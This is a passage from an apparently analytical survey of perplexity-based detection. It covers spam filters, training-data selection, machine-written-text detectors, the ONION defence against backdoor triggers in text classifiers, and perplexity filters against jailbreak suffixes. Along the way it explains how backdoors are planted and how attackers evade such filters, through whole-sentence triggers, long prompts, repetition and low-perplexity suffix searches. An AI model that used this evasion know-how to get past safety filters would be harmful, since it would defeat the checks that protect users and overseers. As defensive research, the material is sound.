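KL(C ‖ P) = Σ p(w | C) log [ p(w | C) / p(w | P) ]

This is the cross-entropy of the comment's words under the post's model, minus the comment's own entropy. The extra bit per race in the eight-horse example is such a divergence. The method needs no collection of known spam. It fits two bell curves to the scores of all the comments on a page, assuming one describes the real comments and the other the spam, and puts the threshold between them.

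Mishne and colleagues tried this on 1,024 comments from 50 blog posts. They had judged 692 of the comments to be spam. The best setting classified 83% correctly, compared with 57% for random guessing that matched the proportions of spam and legitimate comments. It missed 87 spam comments and flagged 87 legitimate ones. The paper gives the false positives as 8.5%, but that is a share of all comments. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate comments that were flagged, which is 87 of 332, or 26%. Many of the errors were comments of three or four words, such as "That sounds cool", which are too short for a comparison.

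Mishne and colleagues also explain that a spammer can beat the method by copying phrases from the post. One spam comment in their collection already used a quotation from Douglas Adams to advertise a pharmacy. They replied that a spammer who imitates every post will leave comments in many different vocabularies that all link to the same site, and that a search engine could detect this by using the links as well as the language.

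Email has no post to compare with, so *Spam Filtering Using Statistical Data Compression Models* (Bratko, Cormack and colleagues, 2006) used two data compression models, one trained on spam and one on legitimate mail. A compression program predicts each symbol from those before it and gives short codes to the symbols it predicts well. A symbol's ideal code length in bits is its surprisal, so dividing a message's compressed size in bits by its original length in symbols gives the model's cross-entropy on that message. The filter assigns the message to the class whose model compresses it better. Frank and colleagues had proposed this method for sorting texts by topic in 2000, with middling results.

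One of the two algorithms, prediction by partial matching, predicts each character from up to six preceding ones and backs off to fewer, much as Katz's model does. The other works on single bits. Neither splits a message into words, which is the step spammers attack in other filters. *Fighting spam with data compression models* (Bratko, 2006) cites a count of more than 10²¹ legible ways to spell "viagra". A filter that learns whole words has to learn each spelling separately, whereas a character model can still recognise the unchanged parts.

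Bratko and colleagues refined the method by updating each model as it processes the message. They give the example of a researcher who gets a lot of spam about prescription drugs and then a genuine email about machine learning for drug discovery. Words like "medicine" and "drugs" are surprising under the model of legitimate mail. They count against the email every time they occur if the model stays fixed, but only the first few times if it is updated.

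The largest test used 92,189 messages, a mix of mail from the Enron corporation and added spam. With thresholds set to flag one legitimate message in 1,000, the compression filters missed 1.2% and 1.8% of the spam, while six established filters missed between 2.6% and 6.9%. At one false alarm in 10,000, however, the widely used SpamAssassin filter missed 7.8%, compared with 9.9% and 14.5% for the compression filters. The compression filters were very hard to confuse with misspellings. When Bratko and colleagues replaced a fifth of all characters at random, making messages practically illegible, the compression filters' performance fell much less than a word-based filter's.

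### Choosing training text by a difference

Moore and Lewis also used two models, but to choose training text. Selecting by perplexity alone, as Lin and Gao had done, favours sentences that are easy for any model to predict. Suppose the aim is to find text resembling parliamentary debates. "Thank you very much" might have an average surprisal of 5 bits per word under both a model of debates and a model of general news. A sentence about a committee's amendments might have 8 bits under the debate model and 11 under the news model. Perplexity alone would favour the first sentence, although the second is better evidence of a debate because the debate model predicts it better than the news model does.

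Moore and Lewis therefore score a sentence s by the difference

H_I(s) − H_N(s)

and keep it if the difference is below a threshold. H_I is the cross-entropy per word under a model of the wanted ("in-domain") text, and H_N the cross-entropy under a model trained on a random sample of the general collection. The thanks score 0 and the amendments −3.

They justify the rule by imagining that the general collection has a hidden part that is like the wanted text. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a sentence belongs to that part is proportional to P(s | I) / P(s | N). The score is the negative logarithm of this ratio, divided by the number of words. The division is needed because the undivided logarithm mostly picked out very short sentences. Its correlation with sentence length was −0.92 in a sample of 1,000 sentences, and selecting by it was not significantly better than choosing at random.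 After the division, the correlation was 0.04.

They used 48 million tokens of European Parliament proceedings as the wanted text and 3.4 billion tokens of news as the general collection. They selected news sentences by several methods, trained a new model on each selection, and measured each model's perplexity on 2,000 sentences of later proceedings. Perplexity was therefore used both to compare sentences and to compare the models trained on them.

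| Selection method | Share of the news text in the best selection | Perplexity on parliamentary text |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 100% | 135 |
| Perplexity under the parliamentary model | 36% | 124 |
| Klakow's method (effect of removing each sentence) | 21% | 111 |
| Difference between two models | under 7% | 101 |

A model trained on less than a fifteenth of the data was better than one trained on all of it. Moore and Lewis called the study preliminary because they had not yet shown that the lower perplexity improved translations, which was the goal. The abstract of *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017), reproduced in Ohio State University's *Clippers 10/13*, objects that the method, by using two models, treats the two collections as opposite ends of one scale. If the collections come from the same distribution, every sentence scores zero and the method cannot rank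 them.

### Sorting the web by resemblance to Wikipedia

The neural language models of the late 2010s needed far more text than anybody could choose by hand, and most of it came from the web. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, describe a system built at Facebook to clean up Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For a single monthly snapshot, it works as follows:

1. Remove duplicate paragraphs, which make up 70% of the text.
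2. Identify the language of each page, and discard the page if the result is too uncertain.
3. Compute the page's perplexity under a model of that language's Wikipedia.
4. Sort the pages of each language into three equal groups, called head, middle and tail, from lowest perplexity to highest.

The models are 5-gram models with Kneser-Ney smoothing, one for each of 48 languages. These were old technology by 2019, but they are fast, which matters when a snapshot contains about three billion pages. Each language has its own thresholds because the spread of scores varied a lot between languages. Wenzek and colleagues attributed this variation to the size of each language's Wikipedia, not to the quality of the web pages. The English model had over forty times as much training text as the Gujarati one.

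To test whether the sorting was meaningful, Wenzek and colleagues trained word representations on each group and tested them on analogies. The English scores were 77.9 for the head, 74.2 for the middle and 62.0 for the tail, and the Polish scores fell in the same order. The head contained journalism and other well-written text. The tail contained pages of bare keywords, but also good texts whose vocabulary differed from Wikipedia's, such as conversational blog comments and specialist forums with their own jargon. They therefore deleted nothing on the basis of its score and let users choose which groups to use.

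Some users were stricter. *CCMatrix* (2019), which searched the cleaned pages for sentences that translate one another, describes the last step as keeping only pages with low perplexity. *Perplexed by Quality* (2022), by Jansen, Tong and colleagues, reports that similar filtering was used for ROOTS, the text collection used to train the multilingual model BLOOM.

### Training the model on harmful text

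Jansen and colleagues wanted to find pornographic and other harmful pages in OSCAR, another collection drawn from Common Crawl. They first tried ordinary classifiers trained on tweets that people had labelled as hateful or harmless. Two of these had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of about 90% on held-out tweets. In a gigabyte of web pages, the existing labels marked 23 pages as harmful, but the two classifiers flagged 75% and 79% of the pages. A classifier trained on labelled web pages still flagged 65%.

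They then reversed CCNet's method by training an n-gram model solely on 23,702 pages labelled as adult content and flagging any page whose perplexity was below a threshold. With the threshold at 13.51, the F1 score on the test set was 99%, and the model flagged 1.01% of the gigabyte, which is at least plausible.

The 99% figure is less impressive than it looks. When the threshold was lowered to 4.22, the F1 score for harmful pages was still 95%, which requires about nine in ten of the harmful test pages to have a perplexity below 4.22. Perplexities that low are far outside the range that Chen and Goodman found typical of n-gram models. The most likely explanation is that many test pages repeated training pages almost word for word, as pages from the same kind of site often do.

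A test on a file not used in training supports this reading. The model caught four of the 31 pages already labelled harmful. It also flagged 1,225 pages without that label, and the comparison cannot show how many of them were harmful. In a file that had supplied some of the training pages, it caught all 28 pages labelled harmful. Jansen and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the kind of harmful content found in the first 900 files of the collection, and that the content elsewhere differed.

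### Three tests and their assumptions

These systems use perplexity in three ways. A clean-text test flags a text with high perplexity under a model of acceptable text. A harmful-text test flags a text with low perplexity under a model of unwanted text. A difference test uses both models and flags a text if its perplexity is lower, by some margin, under the model of unwanted text.

| Test | Flags a text if | Needs | Assumes |
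|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-text | H_clean > T | A sample of acceptable text | Acceptable texts resemble the sample, and unwanted ones do not |
| Harmful-text | H_harm < T | A sample of unwanted text | New unwanted texts resemble old ones, and acceptable texts do not |
| Difference | H_harm − H_clean < T | Both samples | The samples differ, and each text resembles one more than the other |

H is the average surprisal per token, and each test has its own threshold, T. In an invented example of how the tests can disagree, T is 8 bits for the clean-text test, 7 bits for the harmful-text test and −1 bit for the difference test.

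| Text | H_clean | H_harm | Difference | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email | 6 | 9 | +3 | None |
| "Thank you very much" | 3 | 4 | +1 | Harmful-text |
| Specialist forum post | 10 | 12 | +2 | Clean-text |
| Spam like the known spam | 9 | 5 | −4 | All three |
| Random characters | 15 | 15 | 0 | Clean-text |

The difference test raises no false alarms here, because whatever makes a text easy or hard for both models cancels out. It misses the random characters for the same reason. They resemble neither sample, so both surprisals are high and the difference between them carries no information. Only the clean-text test can flag a new kind of attack, but it also flags unusual but harmless text. The filters that Jain and colleagues and others later built for chatbot prompts are clean-text tests.

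### Machine-written text, where low perplexity is suspicious

Detectors of machine-written text again flag low perplexity rather than high. Programs that write with a language model usually choose from the more probable words, because text made from improbable words soon stops making sense. Their writing therefore tends to have low perplexity under a language model. In effect, this is a harmful-text test in which an existing language model serves as the model of unwanted text.

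*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a tool that helps readers detect machine-written text by colouring each word according to its rank in a model's predictions: green for the top ten, yellow for the top hundred, red for the top thousand and purple for the rest. Human writers used words outside the top hundred 2.41 times as often as the generators did. In a trial with 35 students, the colours raised the share of correct judgements from 54% to 72%.

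The ranks were more useful than the probabilities. Gehrmann and colleagues measured how often a method would rate a random machine-written article as more machine-like than a random human one, where guessing would score 0.5. Average word probability, which is closely related to perplexity, scored 0.71, and the distribution of ranks scored 0.87. They also mention a 2008 study that found the opposite pattern in text generated at the time, and attribute the change to better language models. Whether high or low probability is suspicious therefore depends on how the text was generated.

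A low score by itself may only mean that the subject is easy. *DetectGPT* (2023) therefore compares a passage with slight variations of itself. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), a quicker successor, sums up the procedure as perturb, score and compare. One model rewrites a few words of the passage, many times over. Another computes the log probability of the original and of each rewrite. The detector then calculates

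log P(original) − average of log P(rewrites)

A generator has already picked probable words, so most changes to its text lower the probability and the result is clearly positive. People don't choose words according to the model's probabilities, so changes to their text lower the probability less consistently. On machine-written news stories, *DetectGPT* improved on the best earlier method of its type by more than 0.1 on the scale used for GLTR. It requires more computation, because the model has to score every rewrite as well as the passage.

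### False accusations against non-native writers

Simple, conventional English also has low perplexity, whoever writes it. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, compared with 5.19% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the others.

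The two groups of essays differ in more than the writers' first language, so comparing them does not prove that word choice caused the difference in false positive rates. Liang and colleagues found stronger evidence by changing the vocabulary of the essays. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, their average false positive rate fell to 11.77%, even though they were now partly machine-written. When it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, their rate rose to 56.65%. Richer language also made essays that ChatGPT had written from scratch harder to detect. The detection rate on 31 fake college application essays fell from 100% to 13% after ChatGPT was told to make the language more literary.

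Liang and colleagues warned against using such detectors in schools. They acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already an old model.

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, replied with a detector that corrects for how predictable a text ought to be. Their example of the difficulty is a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is machine-written, but "capybara" and "astrophysicist" so rarely occur together that its perplexity is high, and a detector that does not know the request will take it for human work. Binoculars divides the text's average surprisal by a second quantity, the cross-perplexity (in logarithmic form), computed with two closely related models:

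score = −Σ log M₁(xᵢ) / −Σᵢ Σᵥ M₁(v) log M₂(v)

The numerator adds up the surprisals of the actual tokens xᵢ under model M₁. For each position, the denominator takes the surprisal of every possible token v under M₂, weights it by the probability M₁ gives that token, and adds up the results. A strange subject raises both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio changes little. The capybara text scored 0.73, well below 0.901, the threshold under which Binoculars classifies a text as machine-written. Across several kinds of document, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's writing with a false positive rate of 0.01%.

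Hans and colleagues tested it on essays from a website for learners of English. It classified 99.67% of them correctly, wrongly flagging about one in 300, and correcting the essays' grammar did not change the figure. This error rate is far below the 61% for the essays that Liang and colleagues used, though the two sets of essays were different. The experiment also did not test the effect of plain word choice, because it corrected grammar rather than enriching vocabulary.

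The correction does not help with texts that a model has memorised. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and Binoculars classified three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried as machine-written. Sequences of random tokens scored about 1.35 on average, compared with about 1 for human writing. Binoculars confidently classifies such gibberish as human because a language model would almost never produce it.

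## Perplexity against triggers and backdoors in text classifiers, 2018–2022

Spam filters and web cleaners look for whole texts that are unwanted. From 2020, researchers also used perplexity to look for a few words that an attacker had added to an ordinary text to make a classifier give the wrong answer. A classifier is a model that sorts texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. The added words usually don't fit the sentence around them well, so a language model gives them a low probability.

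### Universal triggers

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes an automated search for short strings that push a model towards a chosen answer whatever text they are attached to. The search picks the tokens that make that answer most likely, on average, over many texts. For a classifier of film reviews, it found "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on favourable reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of them. A one-word trigger lowered accuracy to 46% and a ten-word trigger to 13%, so stronger attacks also left more strange text for a detector to find.

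Another task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Putting the word "nobody" before the second sentence made one model label as contradictions 99.43% of the pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first. Many triggers also worked on models that had not been used to find them.

A universal trigger has to work on texts the attacker has never seen, so the search cannot fit it to any one text. The search also does not reward grammatical triggers. Wallace and colleagues called their triggers for GPT-2 "nonsensical" and suggested looking for grammatical ones. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) soon reported triggers that looked natural to human readers.

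### Backdoors

A universal trigger exploits a weakness in an honestly trained model, while a backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants during training. The attacker inserts a trigger word into some of the training texts and labels all of those texts with a chosen category. The resulting model works normally unless the input contains the trigger word. Victims may train on poisoned data from someone else or download a model that already contains the backdoor.

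According to *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022), the first backdoor attack on text used a whole sentence as its trigger and succeeded more than 99% of the time after poisoning only 3% of the training data. A later attack used rare, meaningless words such as "cf", and the backdoor survived further training on clean data. Rare words help the attacker because a common word would keep setting off the backdoor by accident and somebody might notice, but rare words also stand out.

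### How ONION finds the inserted word

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used this to remove triggers before they reach the classifier. Their method needs no knowledge of the trigger and no access to the training data. It works as follows:

1. Compute the perplexity p₀ of the whole sentence with GPT-2.
2. Delete the first word and compute the perplexity p₁ of what remains.
3. Subtract to get the word's suspicion score, f₁ = p₀ − p₁.
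4. Put the word back and do the same for every other word.
5. Delete all the words whose score is above a threshold, and give the remaining sentence to the classifier.

A sentence of n words needs n + 1 perplexity calculations. Qi and colleagues set the threshold as low as they could without hurting accuracy on a sample of normal sentences.

Take the invented sentence "The turgid film was cf too long", and suppose that each word is one token. The surprisals, in bits, are 4 for "The", 14 for "turgid", 4 for "film", 2 for "was", 15 for "cf", 7 for "too" and 3 for "long". They add up to 49 bits, an average of 7, so the perplexity is 2⁷ = 128. Here are the results of some deletions:

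| Deleted word | Total surprisal in bits | Average | Perplexity | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 7.00 | 128 | |
| cf | 30 | 5.00 | 32 | 96 |
| turgid | 39 | 6.50 | 91 | 37 |
| long | 46 | 7.67 | 203 | −75 |
| film | 52 | 8.67 | 406 | −278 |

Deleting "cf" removes its own 15 bits and another 4, because "too long" is easier to predict when it directly follows "was". Deleting "turgid" removes 14 bits but adds 4 by making "film" harder to predict, a net reduction of 10. A deletion lowers the perplexity only if it removes more bits than the sentence's average per word, which is 7 here. "Long" accounts for only 3 bits, so deleting it raises the average. ONION would delete only "cf" with a threshold of 50, but with a threshold of 0 it would also delete "turgid", which the reviewer intended.

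Like *DetectGPT*, ONION compares a text with altered versions of itself, which partly corrects for sentences that are hard to predict throughout. Perplexity alone does not correct for this. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) ranked the training sentences of a film-review dataset by their GPT-2 perplexity. A reviewer would have had to read about 20,000 of the highest-ranked sentences to find 80% of the poisoned ones.

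ONION's correction is incomplete because it subtracts perplexities rather than their logarithms. If deleting a word halves the perplexity, that word scores 64 in a sentence that started at 128, but 500 in one that started at 1,000. A fixed threshold is therefore more likely to flag words in sentences that were already unusual.

### What ONION removed and what it missed

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on film reviews (a dataset called SST-2), tweets that might be offensive (OffensEval) and news in four categories (AG News). They attacked an older type of neural network and BERT, a widely used language model that they trained as a classifier. In some of the tests they trained BERT again on clean data after planting the backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of texts with a trigger that the classifier puts in the attacker's chosen category. Averaged over the datasets and classifiers,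 their results come to:

| Trigger | Success without ONION | Success with ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 98% | 49% |
| Rare words, with an attack designed to survive retraining | 100% | 59% |
| Words of medium frequency | 99% | 21% |
| Common words | 87% | 22% |
| A whole sentence | 100% | 62% |

Across all the tests, ONION lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on normal texts by 0.99 points. Oddly, it worked better against common trigger words than against rare ones, and Qi and colleagues do not explain why. A common word inserted at random into a sentence can have a high surprisal, which explains why ONION catches such words but not why it works better against them.

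The ONION paper looks most closely at rare-word triggers in film reviews, with BERT as the classifier. Of 912 poisoned reviews, ONION deleted the trigger from 690 and missed it in 222. The attack succeeded on all 222 reviews that kept their trigger and on 18% of the others. Some of that 18% were probably ordinary mistakes, since the same classifier got about 9% of normal reviews wrong. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) argues that researchers should not count such mistakes as successes for the backdoor.

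ONION also deleted many innocent words. Only 56% of the words it removed from the poisoned reviews were triggers. Of 1,821 normal reviews, 29% lost at least one word, usually a rare one. Qi and colleagues consider this harmless because the number of deleted words seemed unrelated to accuracy. Their own figures are less reassuring: accuracy was 90% on untouched reviews and 83% on those that lost one word. Reviews with rare words may simply be harder to classify, so the deletions are not necessarily to blame. (The accuracies for the separate groups also average 87.8%, which does not match the overall 89.95% in the same table.)

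Removing a word from a film review usually does little harm, because the classifier can still judge the review from the remaining words. Rejecting the whole text because of one suspicious word does much more harm. With the threshold that Qi and colleagues used, a system that did this would have refused 29% of normal reviews. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) uses ONION's scores in roughly this way, taking a large change in perplexity as a sign that the entire text is poisoned.

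### Triggers that fit together

Deleting one word at a time works badly when the trigger is a whole sentence. One attack used the trigger "I watched this 3D movie". Each word in it is predictable from its neighbours, and deleting one often makes the rest less natural. Even if ONION removes some of the words, the remaining ones may still activate the backdoor.

ONION was even less effective against whole-sentence triggers when Qi and colleagues used it to clean the training data of the film-review classifier. With BERT, it cut the success rate of the rare-word attack by 87 percentage points, but that of the whole-sentence attack by only 3. They suggest that the words ONION left in from the trigger sentence became triggers during training.

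Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, found the same weakness in computer code. Their example trigger was a complete statement that never runs. Every token in it had a suspicion score below zero, while some ordinary tokens in the program scored above zero. They therefore added up each token's scores across the training set, because a trigger recurs in many programs and an accidental oddity usually does not. They also replaced GPT-2 with an n-gram model. In 20 tests, their method found all the poisoned programs, with an average false positive rate of 8.30%. However, it needs many poisoned samples, so it cannot help someone judge a single text.

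Attackers can also avoid odd words. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested ONION against several backdoors on the AG News data. One attack still succeeded 26% to 50% of the time, depending on the model, and two others succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

Other attacks on classifiers replace a few words with near-synonyms, rather than inserting text, until the classifier makes a mistake. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, measured how well GPT-2 perplexity detects four such attacks. At a false positive rate of 10%, it caught between 20% and 77% of the altered texts across three datasets, which they judged inadequate for a detector. They caught 48% to 99% by estimating how unusual a text's representation inside the classifier was.

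They also tried a stronger attacker, who kept altering the text after the classifier had given the wrong answer. This made their own detector somewhat worse and perplexity somewhat better, because the attacker had to change more words.

### Is an improbable text an unfamiliar one?

All these methods assume that a model trained on familiar data will give unfamiliar data a lower probability. Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994, long before ONION, that a system should estimate the probability of each input and decline to judge the improbable ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested the assumption on images and found it could fail completely.

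They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then used it to score photographs of house numbers. They measured the scores in bits per dimension, which is like average surprisal per token, but for the numbers that make up an image. A lower score means the model assigns the image a higher likelihood. They ran the same test with pictures of clothing and handwritten digits.

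| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.46 | House numbers: 2.39 |
| Clothing | 2.96 | Handwritten digits: 1.83 |

In both cases, the model assigned higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images than to images of the kind it was trained on. A filter that rejected improbable images would have rejected photographs of dogs and accepted house numbers. The same happened with two other types of model, one of which predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. Averaging five separately trained models did not help. The effect did not occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to images of animals and vehicles.

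Nalisnick and colleagues explain that house numbers "sit inside" the photographs of animals and vehicles. The average colour values are similar, but those of house numbers vary less. The simplest case is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For data with the same mean and a variance of v, the average log probability density is

−½ log(2π) − v/2

This is higher for v = 0.25 than for v = 1, the variance of the data that the curve describes, because less varied data stay near the peak, where the density is greatest. Making the photographs greyer, which reduces their variance, also raised their likelihood. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

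The same problem arises with a biased coin, so it does not depend on images or on a badly trained model. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which has a perplexity of 1.11. A typical sequence, with 90 heads and 10 tails, has a perplexity of 1.38. The coin will produce 100 heads only about once in 38,000 attempts, so anyone who sees this has good reason to suspect a different coin. A test that flags only high perplexity would miss it, because 100 heads has a lower perplexity than a typical sequence.

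One fix is to compare the likelihoods that two models give the same image, much as Moore and Lewis did with sentences. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) shows that this method can be fragile. One version ranked images of house numbers as less familiar than images of animals and vehicles in about 95% of comparisons. Making the house numbers 1.8 times as bright cut this to 31%, worse than guessing.

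### Changes of style and changes of meaning

Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that their models had captured "low-level statistics rather than high-level semantics". *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) draws a similar distinction for language. It divides a text's features into semantic features, which help determine its category, and background features, which do not. In reviews, "best" and "beautifully" are semantic because they indicate a favourable opinion, while "movie" and "book" are background. A system trained on film reviews encounters a background shift when it is given book reviews. A flight-booking assistant encounters a semantic shift when somebody asks for meal vouchers, because it has no category for the request.

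Arora and colleagues compared two ways to detect unfamiliar texts. One trained GPT-2 further on the familiar texts and treated high perplexity as the sign of an unfamiliar text. The other trained a classifier on the same familiar texts and used low confidence in its prediction as the sign. Perplexity depends on everything in a text, while a classifier's confidence should depend mainly on the semantic features, because the background features are equally likely in every category and cancel out.

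As with GLTR, the score is the share of random pairs that a detector ranks correctly, so guessing would score 50.

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Background | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Background | 97.9 | 66.2 |
| News on five subjects | News on other subjects | Semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 |
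| Four classes of encyclopedia entry | Ten other classes | Semantic | 75.4 | 88.8 |
| Film reviews | The same kind of review, edited to reverse the opinion | Semantic | 53.5 | 63.7 |

Perplexity did better than classifier confidence on 11 of the 12 pairs of datasets that differed mainly in background, but worse on both pairs of news and encyclopedia texts. A separate set of harder tests included reviews that people had edited as little as possible to turn favourable ones into unfavourable ones or the reverse. On these reviews, perplexity did hardly better than guessing.

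Malicious prompts pose a similar problem, because a request for instructions to make a poison can have the same vocabulary, grammar and length as a request for instructions to treat poisoning. This helps explain why GPT-2's perplexity could detect requests with an optimised suffix, whose form is unusual, but not jailbreaks written by people.

The same sensitivity to form produces false alarms. Perplexity separated reviews of businesses from short film reviews almost perfectly, yet a classifier trained on those film reviews correctly classified 94.4% of the business reviews, compared with 93.8% of the film reviews. Someone who sets a filter's threshold on everyday English questions can expect similar false alarms on harmless prompts that contain computer code or a less common language.

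A perplexity filter misses even some unusual forms. In one of the harder tests, which used a single spelling mistake in a sentence, perplexity scored 43.9. A typing error can multiply the perplexity of a short sentence, as it did in "This film is goodd", but perplexity also varies greatly between correct sentences. The error is easy to see only by comparison with the correctly spelled sentence, which a filter does not have.

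Repetition misleads the detector. When the unfamiliar texts contained the phrase "and true is true" five times, perplexity scored 19.6, meaning that it was usually lower for them than for the normal texts. A language model quickly learns from the context to expect the phrase again, so each repetition adds several tokens with very low surprisal. Arora and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this. A long ordinary request can already hide a gibberish suffix by lowering the average surprisal, and repetition lowers it further. If 20 gibberish tokens at 14 bits each come with 380 tokens of a repeated phrase at 0.2 bits each, the perplexity of the whole text is about 1.9, far below that of ordinary prose.

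## The first filters for chatbot prompts, 2023

In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which describes an automated search for unreadable suffixes that make chatbots comply with harmful requests. Suffixes found with small, openly available models could also work on ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots. Zou's team released their code along with AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so others could produce more suffixes.

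By September two teams had tested perplexity as a defence. Both found that it caught nearly all of these suffixes, but they built different filters and tested them on very different data.

### Scoring prompts with the protected model

Jain and colleagues tested how well the standard defences for image classifiers work on chatbots, with a perplexity filter as their example of a detector. They used five openly available chatbots with about 7 billion parameters each, and calculated the perplexity of each prompt from the probabilities of the chatbot that received it. The attacks were 20-token suffixes that the search had found using two of the five chatbots, Vicuna and Guanaco.

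The threshold for whole prompts was the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench. The windowed filter checked consecutive 10-token stretches, and its threshold was the highest perplexity of any such stretch in AdvBench. Setting thresholds this way requires no examples of attacks, so the filter isn't tied to one kind of suffix. It also uses no harmless prompts, so it doesn't limit the false positive rate. To measure that rate, Jain and colleagues ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test set for comparing chatbots.

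| Chatbot | Attacks that worked with no filter | Attacks that passed the whole-prompt filter | Ordinary prompts flagged, whole-prompt filter | Ordinary prompts flagged, windowed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 0% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 70% | 0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 0% | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4% | 1% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 12% | 0% | 7.6% | 7.1% |
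| Average | 52% | 0.2% | 6.3% | 8.9% |

No attack passed the windowed filter on any of the five models. A few passed the whole-prompt filter, but only on ChatGLM, where the suffixes rarely worked anyway.

The false positive rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% across the chatbots, although the prompts and the rule were the same for each. This is probably because a threshold set at a maximum depends only on the most surprising request in the collection, whose score can vary a lot between models. On two of the chatbots, the windowed filter flagged fewer ordinary prompts than the whole-prompt filter, which can happen because the two filters have separate thresholds.

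Jain and colleagues called it "untenable" to drop one harmless prompt in ten. They suggested sending flagged prompts to a second defence instead. One suitable defence they tested has ChatGPT paraphrase the prompt before the chatbot receives it, which rarely leaves the suffix intact. On Vicuna, paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests with no suffix. On Guanaco, the rate fell from 96% to 33%, compared with 31% for requests with no suffix. Paraphrasing every prompt made the answers to ordinary instructions about 10% to 15% worse. Paraphrasing only the flagged prompts would avoid this loss for about nine in ten harmless prompts.

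### What a window adds

The whole-prompt filter did so well partly because AdvBench requests are short. In a long prompt, averaging can hide the suffix, as the earlier example of a 300-token request showed. If n ordinary tokens with an average surprisal of a come before a suffix of m tokens with an average surprisal of b, the suffix raises the average for the whole prompt by

(b − a) × m / (n + m)

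Suppose that 500 ordinary tokens at 3 nats, which have a perplexity of about 20, come before a suffix of 20 tokens at 8 nats. The average is then only

(500 × 3 + 20 × 8) / 520 = 3.19 nats

which is a perplexity of about 24. Ordinary prompts differ from one another by much more than the gap between 20 and 24, so no threshold on the whole prompt could reveal the suffix. A 10-token window that lies entirely inside the suffix has a perplexity of e⁸, or about 2,980, however long the rest of the prompt is.

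Because the windows do not overlap, the position of the suffix also matters. A 20-token suffix fills at least one 10-token window wherever it begins, but a 10-token suffix may fall half in one window and half in the next. Each of those windows then averages 5.5 nats, and the highest perplexity is about 245 instead of 2,980. Starting a window at every token would avoid the problem without another run of the model, since the surprisal of each token stays the same and only the averaging changes.

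Checking a prompt in windows also creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose each ordinary window has a 1 in 500 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A prompt with two windows then triggers the filter 0.4% of the time, and one with 50 windows triggers it 9.5% of the time. A threshold based on one-sentence requests is therefore likely to be too strict for long pasted documents.

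### An attacker who aims for low perplexity

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for suffixes that are both predictable and effective. Jain and colleagues tried this on 100 AdvBench requests, giving low perplexity increasing weight in the search, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a weight of 0.1, almost every attack passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At higher weights, the attacks worked less often than harmful requests with no suffix. Jain and colleagues concluded that the search could not achieve both low perplexity and jailbreaking.

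They also varied the length of the suffix, keeping the weight at 0.1:

| Length of suffix | Attacks that made the chatbot comply | Attacks that passed the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

The 10-token suffixes were best for the attacker on both measures. But an attack has to do both at once, and the two rates alone are not enough to determine what share did. For 10-token suffixes, it could be anywhere from zero to 32%.

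Even if few suffixes pass the filter, a patient attacker who can compute the perplexity can discard the ones that would trigger it and search again. Jain and colleagues replied to this kind of objection that a defence has value if it makes the search much longer, even if it can eventually be beaten. The search they used takes 513,000 model evaluations, and attacks of this type need five or six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers.

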